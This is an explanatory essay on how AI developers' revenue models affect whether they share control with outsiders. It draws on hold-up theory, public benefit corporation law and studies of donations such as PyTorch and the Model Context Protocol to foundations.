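# How commercial goals shape shared governance in AI development projects

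## What can be shared in an AI project, and with whom

An AI project is the work of building and running an artificial intelligence system, such as a chatbot, the large model behind it, or the software engineers use to train such models. Usually one company does this work and makes the decisions. In shared governance, people outside the company hold some power over those decisions. For example, the company may give an investor a board seat, let an independent laboratory examine a model, or hand a piece of software to a non-profit foundation in which its competitors also have a say. Most of these companies have to earn money, and how they earn it affects how much power they can comfortably give up.

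### The decisions at stake

Several kinds of decisions can be shared in an AI project. Technical decisions cover what the project builds next, what data goes into training and whose code it accepts. Release decisions cover whether a model goes out at all, when, to whom and through which platforms. Decisions about prices and licence terms are separate from release, since a company can publish a model and still restrict what others do with it. Safety thresholds set the level of danger at which the developer adds safeguards or holds a model back. Someone also has to choose the leaders, who make most of the other decisions from day to day.

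An ordinary company divides these powers between its board of directors and its shareholders. As the economists Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) describe the usual arrangement, the board hires, evaluates and fires the top managers and ratifies general strategy, while shareholders vote on a shorter list of matters, which can include large acquisitions, new financing and the election of directors. Shareholders would not normally vote on a model's release date or a safety threshold. An outsider who wants influence over either one therefore needs a specific right over that decision or a say in choosing the people who make it.

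### Control, access and money

Control rights are the power to decide what a project does, for example by voting, vetoing, appointing directors or approving code. Access rights are permission to use, study or modify software or a model, with no say in the project's decisions. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the money a project earns, such as shares or a cut of revenue.

An outsider can have a vote in how an AI project is run, a share of its profits, or access to its technology without having the other two. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the developer of the Claude models filed before a planned sale of shares to the public, describes two examples. Trustees with no financial interest in the company elect a majority of its directors through a class of stock that pays them nothing. Business partners hold another class, with the same economic rights as the ordinary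 shares but generally no vote. A programmer who downloads Llama 2, a model that Meta published in 2023, can run and adapt it but gets no share of Meta's profits and no vote on what Meta builds next.

This sort of separation is much older than the current AI companies. Kaplan and Stromberg read the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts allocated cash-flow, voting and board rights separately, using devices such as non-voting stock and agreements about who elects which director. Many of the rights also depended on how well the company did. If it did badly, the investors gained full control. If it did very well, they kept their claim on the money but gave up most of their control. The rights still tended to reinforce one another. Investors with voting and board majorities were also more likely to make the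 founder's shares and the next instalment of funding depend on hitting targets. The study doesn't show what is typical of AI developers today, but it does show that you can't tell how much power an investor has without reading the contract.

### What "democratising AI" can mean

The three kinds of rights help with a phrase that AI companies are fond of. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, noted that Stability AI, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face all professed a commitment to democratising the technology, and found four different things that people mean by it:

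- Democratising use makes it easier for many people to use AI, through lower prices or simpler interfaces, for instance.
- Democratising development helps a wider range of people contribute to designing and building AI systems.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI companies make more widely.
- Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about whether, how and by whom people use, develop and share AI.

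Roughly, sharing the use and development of AI concerns access rights, and sharing its profits concerns cash-flow rights. Only sharing governance concerns control. Seger and colleagues make much the same distinction. They treat use, development and profits as forms of accessibility, and conclude that anyone who just means "available to everyone" would do better to say so.

Their discussion of Stability AI shows why the difference matters. The company let anyone who agreed to its terms of use download and modify its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI made this decision alone, and its chief executive at the time, Emad Mostaque, defended it by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. Seger and colleagues observe that this defence leaves open who should make such decisions, and how.

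Mostaque had a point, because a person with a copy of a model can change it and find faults that the developer missed, which is a real check on the developer. But that person controls only their own copy, not what the company trains next, whether it publishes the result, or what risks it accepts. Sharing money has a similar limit. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, an AI company would bind itself to donate part of its profits once they passed an enormous threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. The recipients might gain a great deal without having any say in how the company earned it.

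Giving the public more say can even reduce access. An AI tool for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a vote, it might well choose to restrict the tool to a few licensed users, and on Seger and colleagues' account that would be democratic. Access can also spread without anyone deciding that it should. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model, the numbers that determine its output, to researchers it approved case by case, and somebody leaked them a week later.

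### Ways of sharing control

Consultation gives outsiders the least power, because the company asks for their views but remains free to ignore them. This is probably why it is open to the widest range of people, including users and members of the public whom the technology affects. The methods vary in quality. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, has brokered non-binding agreements on generative AI. Online consultations can reach far more people, but the participants select themselves, so they have a weak claim to represent anyone else. Seger and colleagues see more promise in representative deliberation, in which organisers draw a sample of the population by lot and give its members access to experts before they make recommendations. Meta has run exercises of this kind in several countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's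 *Shared Code*, a set of proposals for AI companies, suggests standing councils of experts and citizens, whose decisions could be either advisory or binding, though binding decisions would go beyond consultation.

Inspection lets an outsider see what the company would otherwise keep private. The inspector is typically an evaluator who examines models or safety practices on agreed terms, sometimes from inside the company. Business partners can get similar access through an observer's seat on the board, which lets them follow its discussions without a vote. Microsoft had one at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, until 2024. An inspector can report a problem within the limits of the agreement, and a bad report may harm the company, but the company still decides what to do about the problem.

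Contractual conditions go further, since a court can enforce them. They usually favour business partners, lenders and investors, who have something to offer in return. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer protection agency, studied the dealings of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model on its own service before offering it through its partner's cloud. The cloud company could therefore constrain a release decision without needing any votes on the board. To protect a company's mission, the Collective Intelligence Project proposes a similar device, a "golden share" that would let an outside organisation block specified violations.

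The right to appoint directors gives even more control, because the board chooses the managers and can question anything they do. Investors often have this right, trustees who protect a mission sometimes do, and workers do more rarely. The Collective Intelligence Project points to Germany, where employees have representatives on company boards, and to the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, which created a class of employee stock with ten times the votes of common stock. The power of an appointment right depends on the number of seats it covers. One director among nine can argue but be outvoted, while a majority can replace the chief executive.

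The most complete form of sharing is to give the project away. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 cases in which owners donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts such projects. Donated projects move to open governance, which means that no single company controls the software and outside contributors can gain decision-making roles. These contributors are mostly rival companies, makers of compatible products and independent developers. People who are affected by the software but don't help develop it have no obvious way to take part. Neutral rules also don't guarantee that influence is spread evenly. Osborne cites research on OpenStack, a family of free cloud-computing programs, in which about 10% of the companies made 80% of the code changes.

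This ranking is rough because it measures how completely the owner gives up control but ignores how much that control covers. A company that donates a software library still controls its models and prices and chooses its chief executive. Outsiders who appoint most of a company's board have less complete control, but it covers far more than a software library.

### The public benefit corporation

Directors also have legal duties that depend on the organization's legal form, no matter who appoints them. Delaware law governs many large US companies. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), it allows directors of an ordinary corporation to consider the interests of workers, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially. A nonprofit has no stockholders and must put any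 surplus towards its stated purpose.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that can sell shares and pay dividends, but its directors have a broader duty than those of an ordinary company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

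The directors' duty to balance interests is weaker than it sounds. They owe no duty directly to the people the public benefit is meant to help. A balancing decision satisfies the duty if the directors were informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Since 2020, a public benefit corporation has also been able to drop that status without the supermajority vote that Delaware used to require.

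Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, but its Court of Chancery did not rule on what PBC directors owe in a sale of control until 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco summarise the dispute in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, and Cooley gives more detail. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash. Two existing lenders offered new money on terms that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. They also obtained the right to name a majority of the board and to veto mergers, new debt, and the hiring and firing of managers. Other stockholders sued, complaining that the directors who approved the deal had not looked hard enough for a better one.

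The judge dismissed the case. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, but the judge held that this rule cannot apply to directors who must balance several interests. The stockholders had challenged only the directors' search for a better price, and never alleged that the directors had failed to inform themselves about the students or anyone else.

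PBC status gave MPower's directors more freedom, but it didn't give the students a seat on the board. The outsiders who gained power were creditors, who got it by contract. The Collective Intelligence Project doubts that PBC status can hold a company to its purpose over the long run. A company that wants outsiders to have a say has to add another mechanism, such as a trust that elects directors.

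### Where the money comes from

Advanced AI is expensive. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the cost of the models then in training at close to $1 billion each, a remark that the FTC staff quote to explain why developers turn to the big cloud companies. Investors can cover such bills for a while, but in the end a project needs customers, or an owner with some other reason to pay. The main ways of earning money are these:

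| Revenue model | Who pays, and for what | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriptions and paid model access | Individuals pay for extra features or higher usage limits; software developers pay according to how much data they exchange with the model | Paid versions of ChatGPT and Claude |
| Advertising | Advertisers pay to reach people who use an AI product, often free of charge | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
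| Enterprise licences | Companies pay to use a model in their own work or build it into their products | A model inside a search engine or a programming tool |
| Paid extras around free software | Customers pay for support, hosting or added features, while the basic program is free | A start-up that runs its own free software for clients |
| Free software that raises other sales | Customers pay for chips, cloud services or other products that work with the software | A chip maker that improves PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models, so that it runs well on the firm's chips |

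Many companies combine several of these. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes advertising as one pillar of the company's business, alongside subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access for developers. The mix can also shift quickly. At the end of August 2026, OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year. By early December the rate was $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that figure assumes a burst of holiday shopping would last all year.

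Companies using the first three models in the table earn money from the AI product itself, so an outsider with a say over its price, release date or safety limits also has a say over the company's income. But a firm that sells chips or cloud services can let others help run the free software and still charge for those chips or services.

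## Why a company seeking revenue would give up control

A firm that earns its money from chips may be able to afford to share control of its free software, but it still needs a reason to. Running the software alone is simpler, and an open licence already lets everyone use it. The usual explanation in economics is that outsiders hesitate to invest in a technology whose owner can later change the terms. An owner that needs their investment may earn more by giving up some of its power over them.

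### How hold-up works

Economists call this danger hold-up, and it arises because no contract covers everything. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If another print run becomes profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, whoever owns the press decides whether it happens. Grossman and Hart call the power to decide what the contract leaves open a residual right of control, and they define ownership as holding that right.

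In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes the owners of a power plant who are thinking of building it next to a coal mine. They can sign a long-term contract on the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but coal has many possible impurities and nobody can say in advance which will matter. Suppose they build, and ten years later the problem is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can now demand a high price for cleaner coal, because bringing coal from elsewhere would cost the plant a great deal.

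The plant's owners can anticipate this, even if they can't predict that ash will be the problem, so they may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach an efficient bargain in the end, so the loss comes entirely from investing too little or in the wrong place beforehand.

The plant's owners could protect themselves by buying the mine, but the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for better ways to run it. She would need the new owners' permission to try an idea, and they could demand part of the gain. Control therefore does the most good when it is held by the people whose investment matters most.

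Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, use a numerical example to show that ownership can determine whether someone invests in a skill. A chef on a luxury yacht could spend 100 on learning a cuisine that a tycoon, the only possible customer, values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef only has to bargain with the tycoon, because the skipper is easy to replace. The chef then gets half of the 240, or 120, which makes the cuisine worth learning even though its value to the tycoon hasn't changed.

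### Why a promise is not enough

*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI frameworks, the free toolkits that engineers use to build and train models. A chip maker that wants its chips to work well with a framework has to write code that connects the two, and this code has little value elsewhere. The framework's owner could later drop support for those chips. The open licence would still let the chip maker use the framework, but would give it no say in whether the connection keeps working.

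Yue and Nagle expect hold-up to worry chip makers more than firms that build applications with the framework. A chip maker is a complementor, a firm whose product gains value from another firm's technology, and it depends on a specific technical link to the framework. Application builders depend only on the general commands that all users share, which are unlikely to change much, so they can carry on much as before after a dispute with the framework's owner.

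A chip maker can copy open code and develop its own version, which programmers call a fork. Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, note that the threat of a fork encourages dominant contributors to keep other contributors happy. I don't think this threat removes the problem in most cases, since the chip maker would have to maintain its version and persuade engineers to switch to it.

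The owner's promise to treat chip makers fairly is weak assurance, because the owner may profit from breaking it once they have spent their money. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, analysed the same problem with prices. A company with a monopoly on a new product cannot credibly promise customers that prices will be low after they have paid to set the product up. The monopolist can earn more by committing in advance to let competitors in later if those setup costs are large, but it can typically earn just as much without the commitment if they are small.

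Sharing control of a framework works in a similar way. Once a board on which several chip makers vote makes the decisions, the owner can no longer drop support for their chips on its own, so they don't have to rely on its goodwill. This protects them only if the owner actually gives up control. Osborne and colleagues cite research on Eclipse, a set of programming tools that came from IBM, which found that IBM still dominated the projects long after it had set up a foundation to host them. Sharing control may therefore lower the risk of hold-up without removing it.

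### A worked example

Suppose that a chip maker would have to spend 10 to support a framework. It would gain 16 if the owner treated it fairly and 4 if the owner held it up. While the owner has sole control, the chip maker puts the chance of hold-up at 60%, so its expected gain is:

0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.8

That is less than 10, so the chip maker stays out. If the owner shares control and the chance of hold-up falls to 10%, the expected gain becomes:

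0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 4 = 14.8

The chip maker now invests. It would break even at a 50% chance of hold-up, so the owner doesn't have to offer perfect safety.

Now suppose that there are four such chip makers, and that each one's support is worth 5 to the owner. Sharing control brings the owner 20 in all. Whether this is enough depends on how the owner earns its money:

| | Owner that uses the framework in its other products | Owner that sells the framework itself |
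| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the chip makers' investment | 20 | 20 |
| Income lost by giving up control | 12 | 30 |
| Net result | +8 | −10 |
| Best choice | Share control | Keep control |

When the owner in the left-hand column shares control, it can no longer steer the framework entirely towards its own needs. The owner in the right-hand column loses more because the other firms could, for instance, vote to add its paid features to the free version. Sharing control makes sense when the gain from outside investment exceeds the income that control protects.

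Only investment that depends on sharing counts as a gain. If two of the four chip makers would have invested anyway, sharing brings in 10, and even the owner that stands to lose 12 should keep control. The owner may also do less work once it has less at stake. Yue and Nagle stress that sharing control moves incentives from the owner to outsiders rather than creating new ones, so total work on a framework could fall.

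Paying the chip makers to invest appears cheaper than giving up control. With a 60% chance of hold-up, each of the four is only 1.2 short of breaking even, so the owner could pay them all to invest for about 5 and keep control. Hart accepts that such payments work if a contract can specify the investment, and where the work is easy to specify, the owner should probably just pay for it. But while a contract can require a chip maker to deliver some code, it would be hard to prove in court that the chip maker had assigned its best engineers.

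An owner can often also attract outsiders just by opening access. Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004. Giving independent hardware firms more access sped up the development of new devices as much as fivefold. Giving up control of the operating system as well added a positive effect about a tenth as large. Yue and Nagle point out that Boudreau equated control with restrictions on public access, so the result may not apply to software that is already free.

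O'Mahony and Karp (2022) give more weight to control in *From proprietary to collective governance*, which follows one development platform through four forms of governance. Participation grew as access opened but fell when it became unclear who was leading the platform. Outside firms took on leadership roles only after the platform had adopted collective governance. Giving up control without a clear replacement may therefore put investors off, a risk the simple example leaves out.

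### What the rule predicts

If the rule is roughly right, companies will share control of things they do not sell. In *The Economics of Technology Sharing*, Lerner and Tirole (2004) give the example of IBM, which had built much of its consulting business around open software. IBM gave the non-profit Apache Software Foundation half a million lines of code from a database program called Cloudscape. They still expected companies to limit their spending on open projects, because other firms share the benefits without paying.

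A company seeking revenue would likely also share control with the outsiders whose investment it needs. A company developing a software framework would then give priority to chip makers, followed by application developers, and lastly members of the public, who have no investment to offer.

Financial investors are a harder case because they often want a say over the product that earns the money. Hart explains their demands the same way as the power plant's. An investor in the coal mine may fear that its manager will take a huge salary or follow a bad strategy, and no contract can rule out every possibility, so the investor asks for votes. But because investors also want the product to make money, giving them control puts less income at risk than giving it to customers or rivals would.

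Finally, the rule implies that companies will keep control of the product that earns their revenue, though they may let others use it, for example by publishing a model's weights. The rule could not explain a company giving outsiders power over its main product without receiving investment in return.

### Letting others watch and letting them have a say

Some evidence on these predictions comes from software companies that founded open source projects before the current AI boom. West and O'Mahony (2008) compared 12 of these company-sponsored projects and distinguished two ways of being open. Transparency lets outsiders see what is happening and use the result. Accessibility lets them influence the project. Despite its name, accessibility is therefore mostly about control rights. West (2008), in *Managing sponsored open source communities*, sets out how the two differ in three areas:

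| Area | Transparency | Accessibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Outsiders can read the code and follow the work | Outsiders can change the code directly |
| Governance | Outsiders can see how the project makes decisions | Outsiders can take part in the decisions |
| Intellectual property | Outsiders can use the program and read its source code | Outsiders can reuse the code in new programs |

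The right to reuse code is the exception, since it gives outsiders no say in the original project.

Sponsors offered transparency much more readily than control. According to the extracts in the P2P Foundation's *Openness in Open Source Software Development*, 10 of the 12 projects let anyone read the latest code, but only five published a way for outsiders to earn the right to change it. Just two let the community decide when to release a new version. West and O'Mahony thought that sponsors kept this decision so that the timing, features and quality of each release would suit their commercial goals.

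The sponsors that refused outsiders the right to change code recognised that granting it would increase participation. One sponsor that offered membership rights then saw unprecedented growth. This is a small sample, and a project can grow for many reasons, but the sponsors were weighing much the same gains and losses as the owner in the example.

The company behind MySQL, a widely used database, offered the program free under an open licence but charged a substantial fee for a commercial one. In a discussion below Galoppini's *Open Source Communities*, MySQL's community lead, Giuseppe Maxia, admitted in July 2008 that the project had very few outside contributors despite its enormous user base. The company had organised development much as a closed software firm would. It looked for paying customers among its users, so it had less need of outside programmers. Maxia said that the project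 was becoming more open, which suggests that the company also saw a drawback in working this way. West did not object to the business model, only to companies that claimed to serve a noble cause when they "really are just out to make a buck".

### What the owner's sum leaves out

The people in charge of a company may want things other than income, which the rule leaves out. Hart describes a model by the economists Aghion and Bolton in which a founder gets satisfaction from pursuing a vision. An investor with full control might sacrifice that vision for profit, and the founder would usually be too poor to pay the investor to stop. Founders with strong convictions may therefore refuse control to an investor whose money they need, or give it to someone who brings no money but shares their aims.

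A good reputation can make formal sharing less necessary. Yue and Nagle suggest that outsiders may see control as more widely spread when they consider the sponsor fair or idealistic, mentioning Hugging Face, a company known for its open AI tools. If chip makers already put the risk of hold-up at 10%, the owner gains nothing by sharing control, but a company that outsiders distrust has more to gain. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue that programmers follow a project's leaders only if they believe those leaders aren't biased by commercial, political or personal motives.

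A company might also open a project partly to please its engineers. Programmers like others to see their work, and Lerner and Tirole note that this visibility helps firms attract and motivate talented people, though it also helps rivals poach them. Regulation can remove the owner's choice, for example if a law requires outside inspection. A rule that included every possible motive in the owner's calculation would fit any decision, so it couldn't predict which one the owner would make.

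The theory also has a weakness that Hart acknowledges. Two other economists, Maskin and Tirole, showed that fully rational parties could write procedures into their contracts that avoid hold-up without changing who owns what. Hart knows of no real contract that does this, and concludes that people are not fully rational. That is plausible, but it means the theory cannot assume fully rational firms like those in the worked example.

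A more serious omission, at least for AI, is harm to people outside the bargain. Hart's example is a private prison. The government's contract with the prison company may cover food, hygiene and health care in detail but the quality of the guards too loosely. The company can then save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, which harms prisoners and society. Hart and two colleagues cited some evidence that private prisons are more violent, and concluded that the case for them was weak where preventing violence mattered most.

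The power plant can bargain with the mine or build somewhere else, but someone who loses their savings to a fraudster using an AI system has no contract with the developer and no investment to withhold. The owner in the example would still share a framework if doing so caused 50 worth of harm to such people, because it would still compare 20 with 12. It would also refuse to give them a say over a product it sells, even if they needed one, because it would then compare 20 with 30. Competition might make it even less willing to put their safety first.

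## Donating AI software to a neutral foundation

Companies have donated dozens of AI software projects to non-profit foundations since 2018, which provides a good test of the hold-up theory. The software is usually free already, so a donation changes who controls it without changing who may use it. If the theory is right, outside companies should invest more once the original owner can no longer change the terms alone, and chip makers should increase their investment the most.

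### What the donor hands over

Osborne and colleagues compared three large AI projects as they stood in September 2022: Meta's PyTorch, Google's rival framework TensorFlow, and Transformers, a Hugging Face library that helps developers download and adapt existing models. The company behind each project owned the trademark, set the rules for contributors and employed the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go into the software.

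A donor normally gives the foundation the trademark. Anyone can copy open code, but only the trademark's owner decides which copy may use the name engineers know. The foundation also takes over the project's accounts. For PyTorch, Osborne lists the website, the social media accounts and the GitHub repository, where programmers store and change the code. The foundation enforces open governance, so the donor can't change the rules by itself.

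The maintainers usually stay after a project is donated, and most still work for the donor. A maintainer of Elyra, one of the donated projects, told Osborne that such projects "are still driven by the main inventors" and that open governance mostly brings in feedback from more people.

To donate software to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's main home for AI software, a company must be a Linux Foundation member or have a member's endorsement. A technical council then votes on the proposal. The council is made up of representatives from the projects the foundation already hosts and from its premier member companies, so paying members have some influence over what the foundation accepts.

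### Business and technical control at PyTorch

Meta donated PyTorch in September 2022, and the Linux Foundation set up the PyTorch Foundation to run it. A board of member companies decides business matters, such as funding and admitting new board members. The existing maintainers kept making the day-to-day technical decisions. Meta, AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia held the first board seats. IBM, Hugging Face, Intel and several others joined in 2023.

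In practice the business board also deals with some technical questions. Linux Foundation staff told Yue and Nagle that the concerns companies brought to the board included support for particular chips. In the hold-up theory, chip makers worry most about decisions on chip support, which Meta could no longer make alone.

Meta gave up much less of its control over the code. Its own products use the newest version of PyTorch directly, so only Meta employees could carry out the last step of adding a change. Yue and Nagle found that this was still true in July 2024, almost two years after the donation. The Linux Foundation had taken technical control of only the main repository, out of more than 70. An outside company could vote on PyTorch's strategy but still needed someone at Meta to add its code.

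### Why companies say they donate

The 43 donations that Osborne studied date from May 2018 to October 2022. One was PyTorch and the other 42 went to LF AI & Data. He collected 40 of the pitches that donors had made beforehand and 37 of the blog posts that followed, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. Maintainers of 16 projects also filled in a questionnaire about their motives:

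| Motive | Share calling it important | Approximate number out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attracting new contributors | 100% | 16 |
| Wider adoption of the software | 88% | 14 |
| Foundation services, such as marketing | 87% | 14 |
| Open governance | 81% | 13 |
| The company's reputation | 75% | 12 |
| Faster development | 69% | 11 |
| Influence over industry standards | 63% | 10 |

With 16 respondents, one reply changes a share by about six percentage points, so the order of the motives is not very reliable. Respondents could also call several motives important, so the shares do not show which one was decisive. But all 16 wanted new contributors, as the theory predicts, and Osborne concludes that donors mostly treat open governance as a means to other ends.

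The interviews show why outsiders might hold back from a project before it is donated. A maintainer of Ludwig, which began at Uber, said that companies prefer not to contribute to projects started by possible competitors because they don't trust those projects to be fully open. Clients of the consultancy behind Kedro, a tool for data science, also worried, and asked what would happen if its team ceased to exist. One of Kedro's maintainers thought senior managers had agreed to make the code open only because of this pressure.

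Several motives for donating have little to do with the company's income. Developers had driven the decision in 38% of the replies, and managers had made it in 44%. The Ludwig maintainer described the project as his "baby" and donated it so that it would survive after he left the company. Kedro's maintainers were glad to escape their employer's restrictions on chat tools like Slack and Discord.

New contributors don't always reduce the donor's workload. The Kedro team rejected some outside code because it was not good enough, and the Ludwig maintainer warned that training newcomers takes time and money.

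This evidence has weaknesses besides the small sample. Osborne studied only companies that donated, so he could not compare them with companies that considered donating and refused. He also disclosed that he was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation at the time, although a British public research council funded the study. He thinks this role made people more willing to take part. It may also have made them less critical of foundations, a risk he tried to reduce by explaining that the research was independent.

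None of the questionnaire replies came from PyTorch, so the study offers little evidence of Meta's own reasons. A Kedro maintainer guessed that Meta wanted "to destroy TensorFlow", which lacked open governance. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave shareholders a milder explanation, saying that PyTorch's popularity had been very valuable because it helped Meta use outside research. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so it could get this benefit without controlling PyTorch alone.

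### What happened to contributions

In an April 2025 draft, Yue and Nagle measured whether the PyTorch donation brought in more outside contributions. They gathered every code change from April 2020 to September 2023 and used email addresses and online profiles to work out where each of the 4,138 contributors worked. About a third worked for Meta, but they made over 70% of the changes.

Their main measure is the chance that a contributor makes at least one change in a given month. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how this chance changed for one group with how it changed for another over the same period. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in interest in AI, then cancels out. Yue and Nagle treated April to September 2022 as a transition, because Meta was already discussing the plan privately with a few companies. Their regression results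 imply these monthly chances:

| Group | Before | Transition | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.1% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |

After the donation, the chance that chip makers' employees would contribute roughly doubled, and the chance for all outside companies together rose by about 35%. Yue and Nagle report smaller increases, of 47% and about 25%, but they appear to have divided by the level after the change instead of the starting level. The increase for chip makers is statistically significant, but the increase for all outside companies is not, because application developers and cloud providers, whom Yue and Nagle call users, contributed about as much as before or slightly less.

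Meta's figures are harder to interpret. Its participation had been climbing before the donation, peaked during the transition and then fell sharply, as some experienced Meta programmers stopped contributing. The level afterwards was close to the average for the two years before. The fall is not statistically significant if the comparison starts in April 2020, but it is if the comparison starts in May 2020 or later. Yue and Nagle don't claim that the donation caused the fall, since Meta may have given up control because it already planned to invest less.

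Total activity hardly changed. The paper reports a very small net increase in one passage but none in its conclusion. This fits the warning that sharing control moves incentives from the owner to outsiders without creating new ones.

### Does this confirm the hold-up theory?

The best evidence for the theory is that chip makers contributed more after Meta donated PyTorch, while users did not. Users had little to fear from Meta before the donation, so they had little reason to react to it. If the donation had simply made PyTorch more popular, users would probably have contributed more too.

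ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, shortly after the donation, and could have pushed chip makers towards AI software in general. Yue and Nagle therefore also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. The gap between chip makers and other companies widened by 9.8 percentage points more on PyTorch than on TensorFlow, almost the same as the effect within PyTorch alone. Chip makers also tended to do less in the parts of the code that Meta was leaving, which suggests they were not just filling in for Meta.

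Some details fit less well. Most of the chip makers' increase came during the transition, before almost anyone outside Meta knew about the donation. Yue and Nagle suggest that early board members had heard about it in private. But the increase came from chip makers that were not on the first board, and it is unclear how many of them knew. Intel, for instance, joined the board only in October 2023.

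It is also strange that companies without a vote responded more than companies with one. Those without a vote no longer depended on Meta alone, but they now depended on a board that included their competitors Nvidia and AMD. Yue and Nagle treat a board seat as a sign that a company intends to take part, not as the cause. Nvidia, which had a seat, contributed less after the donation. Yue and Nagle think Nvidia had little to gain, since its chips were so popular that PyTorch could hardly stop supporting them.

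The study covers one donation, which affected every group of contributors at least slightly. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, which had no part in the analysis and might have preferred a more flattering result. The evidence makes it fairly likely that Meta's control had deterred some chip makers, but it is much weaker evidence that donating a project increases the total work on it.

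### Two projects that companies kept

Outside companies contribute to software that a rival controls, but Osborne and colleagues found that the host company made roughly 80% or more of the code changes in TensorFlow, in Transformers, and in PyTorch before its donation. They also interviewed ten outside contributors, a small share of the 350 they had emailed.

Chip makers already had some influence over PyTorch through private meetings with Meta's engineers. One interviewee had worked for a competitor of AMD. If a fault in AMD's code slowed the interviewee's team down, the team would urge Meta to keep AMD's changes away from its part of the software. These meetings may explain why Nvidia didn't need a board to protect it. They didn't help companies that weren't invited, and outsiders found it hard to contribute where the discussion relied on confidential information about new chips.

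Google kept TensorFlow more closed. It discussed important proposals internally, and a regular outside contributor could understand one small area but not the plan for the whole project. Google did not depend on selling TensorFlow, so the simple rule that companies share what they don't sell would have predicted a donation. Google may have kept control because the framework had to serve its own research and products. The rule allows for this but is hard to test when nobody outside Google knows how much that control was worth.

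Hugging Face is a clearer case, because its open software was critical to its business. It once moved another of its programs, text-generation-inference, from an open licence to a restrictive one without consulting the community. A handful of companies responded by developing their own version. One of them, a start-up, also stopped contributing to all of Hugging Face's open projects. An employee there told Osborne and colleagues that this "would never have happened at a foundation project". Another interviewee thought start-ups were generally riskier hosts than large companies, because they are under more pressure to earn money from their software.

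### The Agentic AI Foundation

The newest large example concerns AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with other software. An agent that books a trip, for example, has to connect to calendars, airlines and payment systems. Anthropic developed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common set of rules for such connections, and donated it to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and started with two other projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block donated goose, a free program for running agents.

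The donors kept the products that earn them money. Anthropic still sells access to Claude, and OpenAI to its own models. Both products become more useful when they connect to more tools. A software company is more likely to build an MCP connection if Anthropic can't later change the protocol to suit Claude. These donations therefore fit the theory better than TensorFlow does.

*Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes four more projects that the foundation took in in October 2026. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that agents can load as needed. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv, which provides environments for training agents, and Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox, which provides isolated environments for running their tasks. OpenAI contributed Open Responses, a common format for requests to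 models and their answers.

Of the donated projects, Open Responses is the closest to something a donor sells. If developers can use one format for every provider, they can leave OpenAI more easily. But the format builds on the one OpenAI already used for its own customers, so competitors have to adapt more than OpenAI does. OpenAI may gain more from setting the standard than it loses from easier switching, and it doesn't have to give anyone else a vote on its models or prices.

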